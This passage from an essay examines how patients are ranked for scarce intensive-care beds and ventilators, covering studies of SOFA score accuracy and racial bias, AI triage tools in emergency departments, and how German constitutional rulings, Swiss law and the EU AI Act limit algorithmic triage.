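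Ranking new patients for the last few beds hardly helped, and most of the gain came from ex-post triage, which withdraws treatment from some patients to free beds for others. Patients normally arrive one at a time, so a hospital seldom has many empty beds to share out at once. Anyone who defends ranking because it saves more lives therefore also has to defend withdrawing treatment, as White and Lo do. Like SIAARTI, they treat intensive care as a trial. They would tell families this from the start and make the trial long enough for patients who recover slowly.

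The lower death rates in the right-hand column cover only patients who got a bed. This also limits what can be concluded from the result for disabled people cited earlier against the comparison with eugenics. Garber and colleagues note that ranking turned away a disproportionate number of patients with disabilities or earlier illnesses. The averages in the table imply that these patients had about 42 of the 60 beds under lots and 36 under ranking throughout. Because the 36 were less ill, about 25 of them survived, compared with 24 of the 42. Among the other patients, the number of survivors rose from about 15 to 20. As a group, the disabled and ill patients therefore had no fewer survivors under ranking, but almost all the extra survivors were other patients.

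These figures are weak evidence about disability in particular. Nine in ten patients in the combined group had high blood pressure, diabetes or heart disease, and only one in ten had Down's syndrome or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal nerve disease. For Down's syndrome, the researchers used the increased risk of needing intensive care as a stand-in for the risk of dying there. They also assumed that doctors knew the risks, which means $q = 1$ in the worked example. In one test they made doctors overestimate or underestimate every risk by 10%, but an error that is the same for everyone doesn't change the ranking.

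In *Interpretable Machine Learning for Resource Allocation with Application to Ventilator Triage*, Grand-Clément, Goyal and colleagues (2021) used records of real patients and got a less favorable result for official rules. The records covered 807 people whom hospitals in the Bronx put on ventilators for Covid-19 in spring 2020. The hospitals never ran out of ventilators, so the records show who survived with treatment. The researchers simulated a shortage and compared first come, first served with New York State's 2015 triage rule, which sorts patients by SOFA score at the start and again after 48 and 120 hours.

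Of the 807 patients, 543 died even with enough ventilators. With only 180 ventilators, and assuming that 99% of patients without one would die, average deaths rose to 585.3 under first come, first served and 582.9 under the state's rule, which therefore saved two or three more people. At the first decision, the state's rule was worse than chance, since more than 40% of the patients it excluded would have survived on a ventilator, compared with 32.7% of all patients. This is a realistic case of $q$ below 0.5. The rule did better at the later decisions, once doctors had seen how patients responded.

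Grand-Clément and colleagues then used a computer to search for a better rule among small decision trees that staff could read and the public could debate. The resulting rule excluded patients with a SOFA score of 11 or more at the start and 10 or more later. It led to 574.1 deaths, so about 31 people died because of the shortage instead of 42. A rule not limited to readable trees led to 568.5 deaths. Adding other illnesses did not help, and adding age made the results worse. The researchers built and tested the trees on the same patients, so the gain might be smaller elsewhere. The study gives some support to both sides, since a rule based on data can save lives, but the one New York had published was hardly better than ignoring prognosis.

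### Errors that fall on one group

A score can save more people overall and still be unjust. Suppose it ranks 80 of the 100 pairs correctly and 20 wrongly. It saves 70 people, 15 more than a coin toss would. Suppose also that the patient with the better chance is Black in exactly those 20 pairs. None of these 20 patients gets the ventilator, whereas a coin toss would have given it to about ten of them, and eight would have lived. They bear all the harm from the score's mistakes so that others can benefit. The hospital can't justify this by its own rule of treating the patient with the better chance, because in these pairs it treated the other patient. If the errors were random, all patients would at least share the risk.

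In *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality*, Miller, Han and colleagues (2021) found something close to this with SOFA. They studied 95,549 Black and white intensive-care patients at 118 American hospitals in 2014 and 2015. Black patients were less likely to die than white patients with the same score. The difference seemed to come partly from the kidney component, which uses creatinine, a substance in the blood whose level tends to be higher in Black people than in white people with equally healthy kidneys.

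Miller and colleagues applied the SOFA thresholds of three published triage plans, including the one by White and Lo. In that plan's highest priority group, 2.7% of Black patients and 3.8% of white patients died. To make the risks equal, the researchers had to raise the threshold for Black patients by two points. By this measure, the plan would have wrongly denied top priority in 15.6% of Black patients' admissions, and in a severe shortage only patients with top priority get a place. A Maryland plan with a more generous threshold would have wrongly denied top priority in 6.5%.

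The result agrees with Ashana's, but none of these patients had Covid-19. *The Impact of Black Race on Pneumonia Severity Scoring Systems* cites another pre-pandemic study, of 166,751 patients, in which SOFA and two other scores predicted too many deaths among both Black and Hispanic patients.

The evidence from Covid-19 is less clear. In *Assessment of a Crisis Standards of Care Scoring System for Resource Prioritization*, which covers 498 intensive care patients during a surge, Black patients were nearly twice as likely as all other patients to be in the lowest priority group. *Racial disparities in the SOFA score among patients hospitalized with COVID-19*, a study of 2,320 patients in Connecticut, found that Black patients were more likely to have a score of 6 or higher. But higher scores don't prove that the scoring was wrong, because these patients may have been sicker. *The potential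 impact of triage protocols on racial disparities in clinical outcomes* is more informative because it found that Black patients had higher scores but no significant difference in hospital deaths. This suggests that SOFA overestimated their risk, though the study may have missed a real difference in deaths.

Miller and colleagues discuss a remedy that reserves some places for people from disadvantaged areas and ranks patients only within each category. This would limit how much harm the score's errors could do to one group, but it would not correct the score.

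### Triage programs in emergency departments

Studies of AI triage often concern emergency departments. *Covid-19 triage in the emergency department 2.0* used the records of 3,543 patients, mostly from Germany, to test how well different procedures predicted whether a patient would go home, to a ward or to intensive care. The written guideline was right for 27% of patients, an improved version for about 51%, a combination of AI and human-made rules for about 73%, and the best machine-learning programs for up to 78%.

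The gap looks smaller given that 69% of these patients went to a ward, so a program that sent everyone there would have been right that often. The combined version was most useful for intensive care, where it identified 72% of the patients who went there. The comparison used only old records, so no doctors worked with the combined version.

The researchers also tried adding a fourth destination, palliative care, and assigned it to every patient who had died. This brings emergency-department triage close to what *Triage 4.0* warns about. The programs identified only 34% to 53% of the patients who died, and the share of intensive-care patients they identified fell to between 7% and 31%. The researchers advised against using the category because of both these results and ethical concerns.

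Human triage is not very reliable either. Sibilio, Van Grootven, Mettler and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Mis-triage in Emergency Departments (RemEDy)*, cite error rates of about 15% to 33%, even though staff use established systems. They plan to observe triage in seven Swiss emergency departments and develop an AI tool to support staff, with final results due in 2029. They say researchers still know too little about whether such tools reduce errors or make triage fairer in everyday use.

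Disaster triage is closer to the problem of scarcity, because rescuers may have to leave some people behind. Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, considers the ethics of drone swarms that help rescuers find and prioritise victims, but does not measure how well the swarms perform. A more accurate ranking would not help someone the drones never detected, and Longo warns that responders may overlook needs that are hard to measure if rescue comes to depend on being visible to the system.

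## What constitutional law and AI law permit

Germany's Constitutional Court has ruled on triage twice, so German law is the best place to look for an answer to the question in *Triage 4.0*'s subtitle. The answer depends on what a program calculates. A doctor may use an estimate of whether a patient will survive the present illness, but the state may not rank patients by the worth of their lives, and probably not by how many years they have left. Neither ruling was about software, so their implications for programs have to be inferred from what the judges said about doctors and parliament.

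### Human dignity and the weighing of lives

Under Article 1 of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution of 1949, human dignity is inviolable and the state must respect and protect it. The state can limit most constitutional rights for a strong enough public interest, but not dignity, and parliament can't abolish its protection even by amending the constitution. German judges often explain dignity with a formula that goes back to Kant, under which the state must never treat a person as a mere object.

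The best-known application concerns hijacked aircraft. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, parliament passed an Aviation Security Act that let the defence minister order the air force to shoot down a passenger plane if attackers meant to use it as a weapon. The Constitutional Court voided this power in February 2006 because the state would be using the innocent passengers as objects to save people on the ground. The judges held that a life has the same protection however long it will last, rejecting the argument that the passengers would die within minutes anyway. A program that scored people by their worth would clearly fail this test, but the judgment offers less guidance on survival estimates, because a doctor who gives the last ventilator to one of two waiting patients does not kill the other.

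German lawmakers have also dealt with self-driving cars, which first worried Helbing and Seele. Since July 2021, four months before *Triage 4.0* appeared, German law has forbidden a car's software to weigh people by personal characteristics when the car cannot avoid endangering one life or another. This is nearly the opposite of the law the two had feared.

### Lives or years of life

In *Corona-Triage and Human Dignity* (Verfassungsblog, 2020), the constitutional lawyer Mathias Hong applied the 2006 judgment to the pandemic. He argued that the state has more freedom in choosing whom to rescue than in choosing whom to kill. If a rescue service can search for only one of two groups after an avalanche, it may search for the larger one. But the state may not choose for just any reason. In Hong's view, ordering doctors to save as many years of life as possible would violate human dignity, because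 it would treat life as a commodity to be added up.

Hong's example comes from the philosopher Weyma Lübbe. A 60-year-old woman will die without a ventilator and has a 70% chance of survival with one. A 20-year-old man has a 70% chance without it and almost 100% with it. Suppose that, if they survive, she would live another 25 years and he another 60. Giving her the ventilator gains $0.7 \times 25 = 17.5$ years on average and giving it to him gains about $0.3 \times 60 = 18$, so a rule that maximises years of life gives it to him. Over 100 such pairs, about 100 people live if the man always gets the ventilator and 140 if the woman does, so the rule gains about 50 years of life in total but about 40 more people die.

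In this example, a program that estimated only each patient's chance of survival with a ventilator would also choose the man, since almost 100% is more than 70%. To save the most lives, the program would have to estimate how much a ventilator adds to each patient's chances, which also requires knowing how patients fare without one.

The Hans Albert Institute, a think tank, defended counting years in a May 2021 critique of the German Ethics Council (Deutscher Ethikrat), whose position was close to Hong's. The critique's eight authors, among them the philosophers Dieter Birnbacher and Thomas Metzinger, argued that a doctor can compare what two patients stand to lose without adding anything up. If one patient is about to lose an arm and another both arms, the doctor treats the second patient first, and nobody concludes that this person is worth more. In the same way, they argued, a 40-year-old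 has more to lose by dying than an 85-year-old.

They also described a case where comparing patients and adding up their gains lead to different choices. Patient A needs a ventilator for three weeks, which raises his chance of survival by 70 percentage points. Patients B, C and D need it for one week each and gain 50 points each. Adding up the gains favours B, C and D, because treating them saves 1.5 lives on average instead of 0.7. Comparing A with each of the others in turn favours A, because he has the most to lose.

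This is a good reply to the charge that anyone who counts years must be a utilitarian, but it does little for the woman in Lübbe's example. With only two patients, comparing the expected years at stake gives the same result as maximising them, and she loses by 17.5 to 18. The institute has other ways to protect her, since it accepts urgency as a criterion and mentions a weighted lottery that would leave every patient some chance. But it also wants to give young people a bonus for having had fewer years of life, which would count against her again.

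### The order of December 2021

The Federal Constitutional Court ruled on triage a month after *Triage 4.0* came out, in *Risks of disadvantages for persons with disabilities in triage situations* (order of 16 December 2021). Nine people had complained that parliament was doing nothing to protect disabled patients if intensive-care beds ran out. Article 3 of the Basic Law forbids disadvantaging anyone because of a disability. The judges held that when lives are at risk, the state must also protect disabled people from discrimination by others, including doctors. They found that parliament had taken no effective measures and said it must do so as soon as possible.

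The order distinguishes between short-term and long-term survival. Doctors may consider whether a patient will survive the "acute medical episode", because this does not involve judging what the patient's life is worth. If they considered long-term survival, people whose disability shortens their life, or seems to, would regularly lose out on treatment. The aim would then be "maximising human lifespans as such" rather than the patient's survival. This reasoning is closer to Hong's position than to the Hans Albert Institute's, although the judges were considering disability and did not have to decide about age alone.

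In Germany, it would therefore be hard to defend SIAARTI's rule of favouring longer life expectancy, the part of White and Lo's score that covers longer-term survival, or a program trained to predict death within five years. A program trained to predict death during the hospital stay comes much closer to what the Federal Constitutional Court allows.

The judges did not discuss algorithms, but they did discuss a points scale. DIVI's guidelines referred to a frailty scale developed for other purposes. The judges had no objection to scales as such, which can speed up urgent decisions and make them more consistent. They were concerned that someone who needs help with daily life because of a disability might get a high frailty score without being any less likely to survive the illness. The same reasoning should apply to software, so a score may be unlawful if it measures the wrong thing, but not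 simply because a machine calculates it.

The order partly supports *Triage 4.0*. According to the judges, dignity prohibits "any weighing of life against life", and the attending doctors have final responsibility for medical assessments. But they added that dignity doesn't prevent parliament from setting criteria for who gets scarce treatment. They also found the Physician's Pledge, with which the paper's argument begins, "overly vague" as protection against discrimination.

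### Section 5c and the ruling of 2025

Parliament responded in December 2022 with section 5c of the Infection Protection Act, which the Library of Congress' *Germany* (2025) summarises. Doctors could choose whom to treat only by patients' current and short-term probability of survival, and were not to consider disability, age or frailty. Two doctors with at least two years' experience in intensive care generally had to examine the patients independently and agree. The section covered only shortages caused at least partly by a communicable disease, so it would not have applied after an earthquake.

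These rules barred any program that scored people's worth. A program that estimated survival could have advised the two doctors but not replaced either of them, and their judgements would hardly have been independent if both had seen its score first. The ban on considering age would also have caused problems for existing tools such as the 4C Mortality Score, which Wynants and colleagues picked out as promising and which takes up to 7 of its 21 points from age. Age helps predict who will survive Covid-19, so it's debatable whether the ban covered this use, but a hospital using the score would have taken a legal risk.

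Section 5c also banned ex-post triage. A critic argued on Verfassungsblog in January 2024 that the ban made the other rules practically irrelevant. The simulation by Garber and colleagues gives some support to that view, since most of the gain from ranking patients came from reassigning beds already in use.

Fourteen doctors, supported by the doctors' union Marburger Bund, challenged the section, and the Constitutional Court voided all of it in an order of 23 September 2025, published on 4 November. The official formula in the Bundesgesetzblatt's *Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2025), the federal law gazette, names Article 12(1) of the Basic Law, the freedom to choose and practise an occupation. The reasoning had three steps, as the Library of Congress explains:

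1. The freedom to practise medicine includes a doctor's freedom to choose the appropriate treatment, and section 5c restricted it.
2. Only a law that meets all the requirements of the Basic Law can justify such a restriction. One requirement is that the body that passes the law has the power to do so.
3. The federal parliament lacked that power. Legislation belongs to the states unless the Basic Law assigns it to the federation, and none of the federal powers covered these rules.

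Federal lawmakers may legislate against communicable diseases, but section 5c dealt with the consequences of the pandemic rather than fighting it, according to a summary by the Deutscher Behindertenrat, the German Disability Council. Two of the eight judges dissented from the decision to void the section. The doctors had also invoked their freedom of conscience, but that complaint failed because they had described their work in general and no specific treatment decisions.

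The court therefore did not decide whether the content of section 5c was constitutional. In the 2006 aviation case, it had also found that the federation lacked the necessary power, but it went on to rule on dignity; this time it ruled only on power. It neither approved ex-post triage nor withdrew its 2021 distinction between short-term and long-term survival.

With section 5c gone, general criminal law again governs ex-post triage. The legal scholar Svenja Behrendt describes the prevailing view in *Smartes Entscheiden in Konstellationen der Triage*. A doctor with two waiting patients whose claims are equal may treat either, because nobody can fulfil both duties. On this view, disconnecting a patient is lawful only if the interest it protects substantially outweighs the one it harms, and one life does not outweigh another. Behrendt rejects the idea that harming by acting is always worse than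 harming by failing to act, but she thinks a patient already in treatment usually has the stronger claim if both are equally ill. A doctor who followed a program's advice to move a ventilator from one patient to another would thus still risk prosecution.

### What the states have done since

The duty to protect disabled patients still exists and now falls mainly to the sixteen states. Two days after the ruling became public, the federal and state commissioners for people with disabilities demanded, in *Triage-Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2025), that the states adopt uniform rules without delay. The Senat von Berlin (2025), the city-state's government, promised on 24 November to work towards such rules. In reply to a further question of 4 December, *Triage-Regelungen des Infektionsschutzgesetzes für verfassungswidrig erklärt*, it said the states were still discussing a common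 approach. No state appears to have passed a law on scarcity triage by late 2026.

The federal parliament passed a reform of emergency care on 15 October 2026 (Hausding, *Bundestag verabschiedet Reform der Notfallversorgung*, 2026). The Bundesrat, which represents the states, let it pass on 20 November (Deutsches Ärzteblatt, *Bundesrat lässt Notfallreform passieren*, 2026). The reform provides for digital initial assessments at all the main contact points for emergency care, and the health ministry expects these assessments to direct patients to the right place (BMG, 2026). Software will therefore play a larger part in German triage, but in the everyday kind that ranks patients by urgency.

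### A permitted criterion with biased data

Behrendt's article is one of the few legal works to cite *Triage 4.0*, though only in a footnote about the hope that software will predict faster and better than people. She identifies a problem that distinguishing short-term from long-term survival does not solve. Suppose a disabled patient survives the treatment but dies a week, a month or a year later, partly because of the disability. Behrendt asks in which of these cases the patient has "survived". A doctor can leave the question open, but a programmer has to settle it because a model must be trained on a fixed outcome. The choice between death within 28 days and death within a year may decide whether the program uses the permitted criterion or the forbidden one.

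Training data can also introduce discrimination. If doctors treated disabled patients less intensively in the past and more of them died as a result, a program trained on their records will learn that disability lowers the chance of surviving treatment. Its output then looks like an estimate of short-term survival, which is lawful, but passes on the discrimination. Removing disability from the inputs may not help, because other facts in the record, such as medication or place of residence, can reveal it.

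Behrendt doubts that a doctor checking the result would notice. The prediction will usually look plausible, and people tend to rely too much on a machine's advice. Researchers call this automation bias, and she considers it practically unavoidable here. She doesn't reject software, though, because doctors also discriminate and may take longer to decide. She hopes for closer cooperation between disciplines and for specially trained staff who can interpret the programs. She also sees a use for AI in tracking free beds across hospitals, which saves time without selecting patients.

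Even with a perfectly fair program, a doctor may lawfully choose either of two patients with equal claims, and so could choose the non-disabled patient every time without breaking the law in any single case. Behrendt suggests that hospitals record such choices and that the law require them to balance out over time. A lottery would have much the same effect. On her account, the law doesn't require the equal chances that Helbing and Seele wanted, but it would seem to let a doctor draw lots between patients with equal claims.

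### The Swiss constitution

The rule that Helbing and Seele quoted in the *Neue Zürcher Zeitung* comes from Article 36 of the Swiss constitution. The state may restrict fundamental rights if the restriction has a legal basis, serves a public interest and is proportionate, but it may never violate their core, a limit that resembles the German guarantee of dignity. The ban on the death penalty is a clear example of this core, but the article doesn't determine which of two patients should get a ventilator. The Swiss Academy of Medical Sciences told hospitals in 2020 to base such decisions on short-term prognosis. A ruling like the German one of 2025 could hardly happen in Switzerland, where courts have to apply federal statutes, even those they consider unconstitutional.

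### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act of 2024 is a European Union regulation, so it applies in Germany, Austria and the Netherlands but not in Switzerland. Unlike the German constitutional guarantees, which mainly bind the state, it also applies directly to private hospitals and software companies. The Act bans a few uses of AI and sets special duties for a longer list of "high-risk" uses, which includes "emergency healthcare patient triage systems". The entry doesn't distinguish between ranking patients by urgency and deciding who goes without treatment, so it probably covers both.

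A ban on social scoring has applied since February 2025. Nobody may sell or use AI that rates people over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics if the score leads to unfavourable treatment in an unrelated context, or to treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate. A hospital that allocated operations by customer lifetime value, as Helbing and Seele imagined, would very likely break this rule, because it would use shopping data to decide about medical care. By contrast, makers may sell a program that estimates survival from medical data for a medical purpose if they meet the high-risk duties.

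Makers must examine their training data for biases that could harm people's health or lead to discrimination, which formally addresses Behrendt's worry. They must also design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseers need to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and be able to disregard or reverse its output or stop the system. Hospitals must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

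This falls short of what *Triage 4.0* demands. The Act requires that a person can overrule the program, but not that a person makes each decision afresh. It generally requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it when a program identifies people at a distance by their faces or other bodily features. It has no such rule for triage, although section 5c had required two doctors. The Act does not cover software that only carries out rules written by people, so it may not apply to simple scores at all. A SOFA calculator is probably exempt, despite the errors that Miller and colleagues found.

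Data protection law may close part of the gap. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that calculating a score can be such a decision if others rely heavily on the score. By the same reasoning, a hospital could not avoid the restriction by having a doctor approve whatever the program recommends.

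The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including emergency triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. On that timetable, a hospital using a triage program in late 2026 doesn't yet have to provide the human oversight the Act requires.
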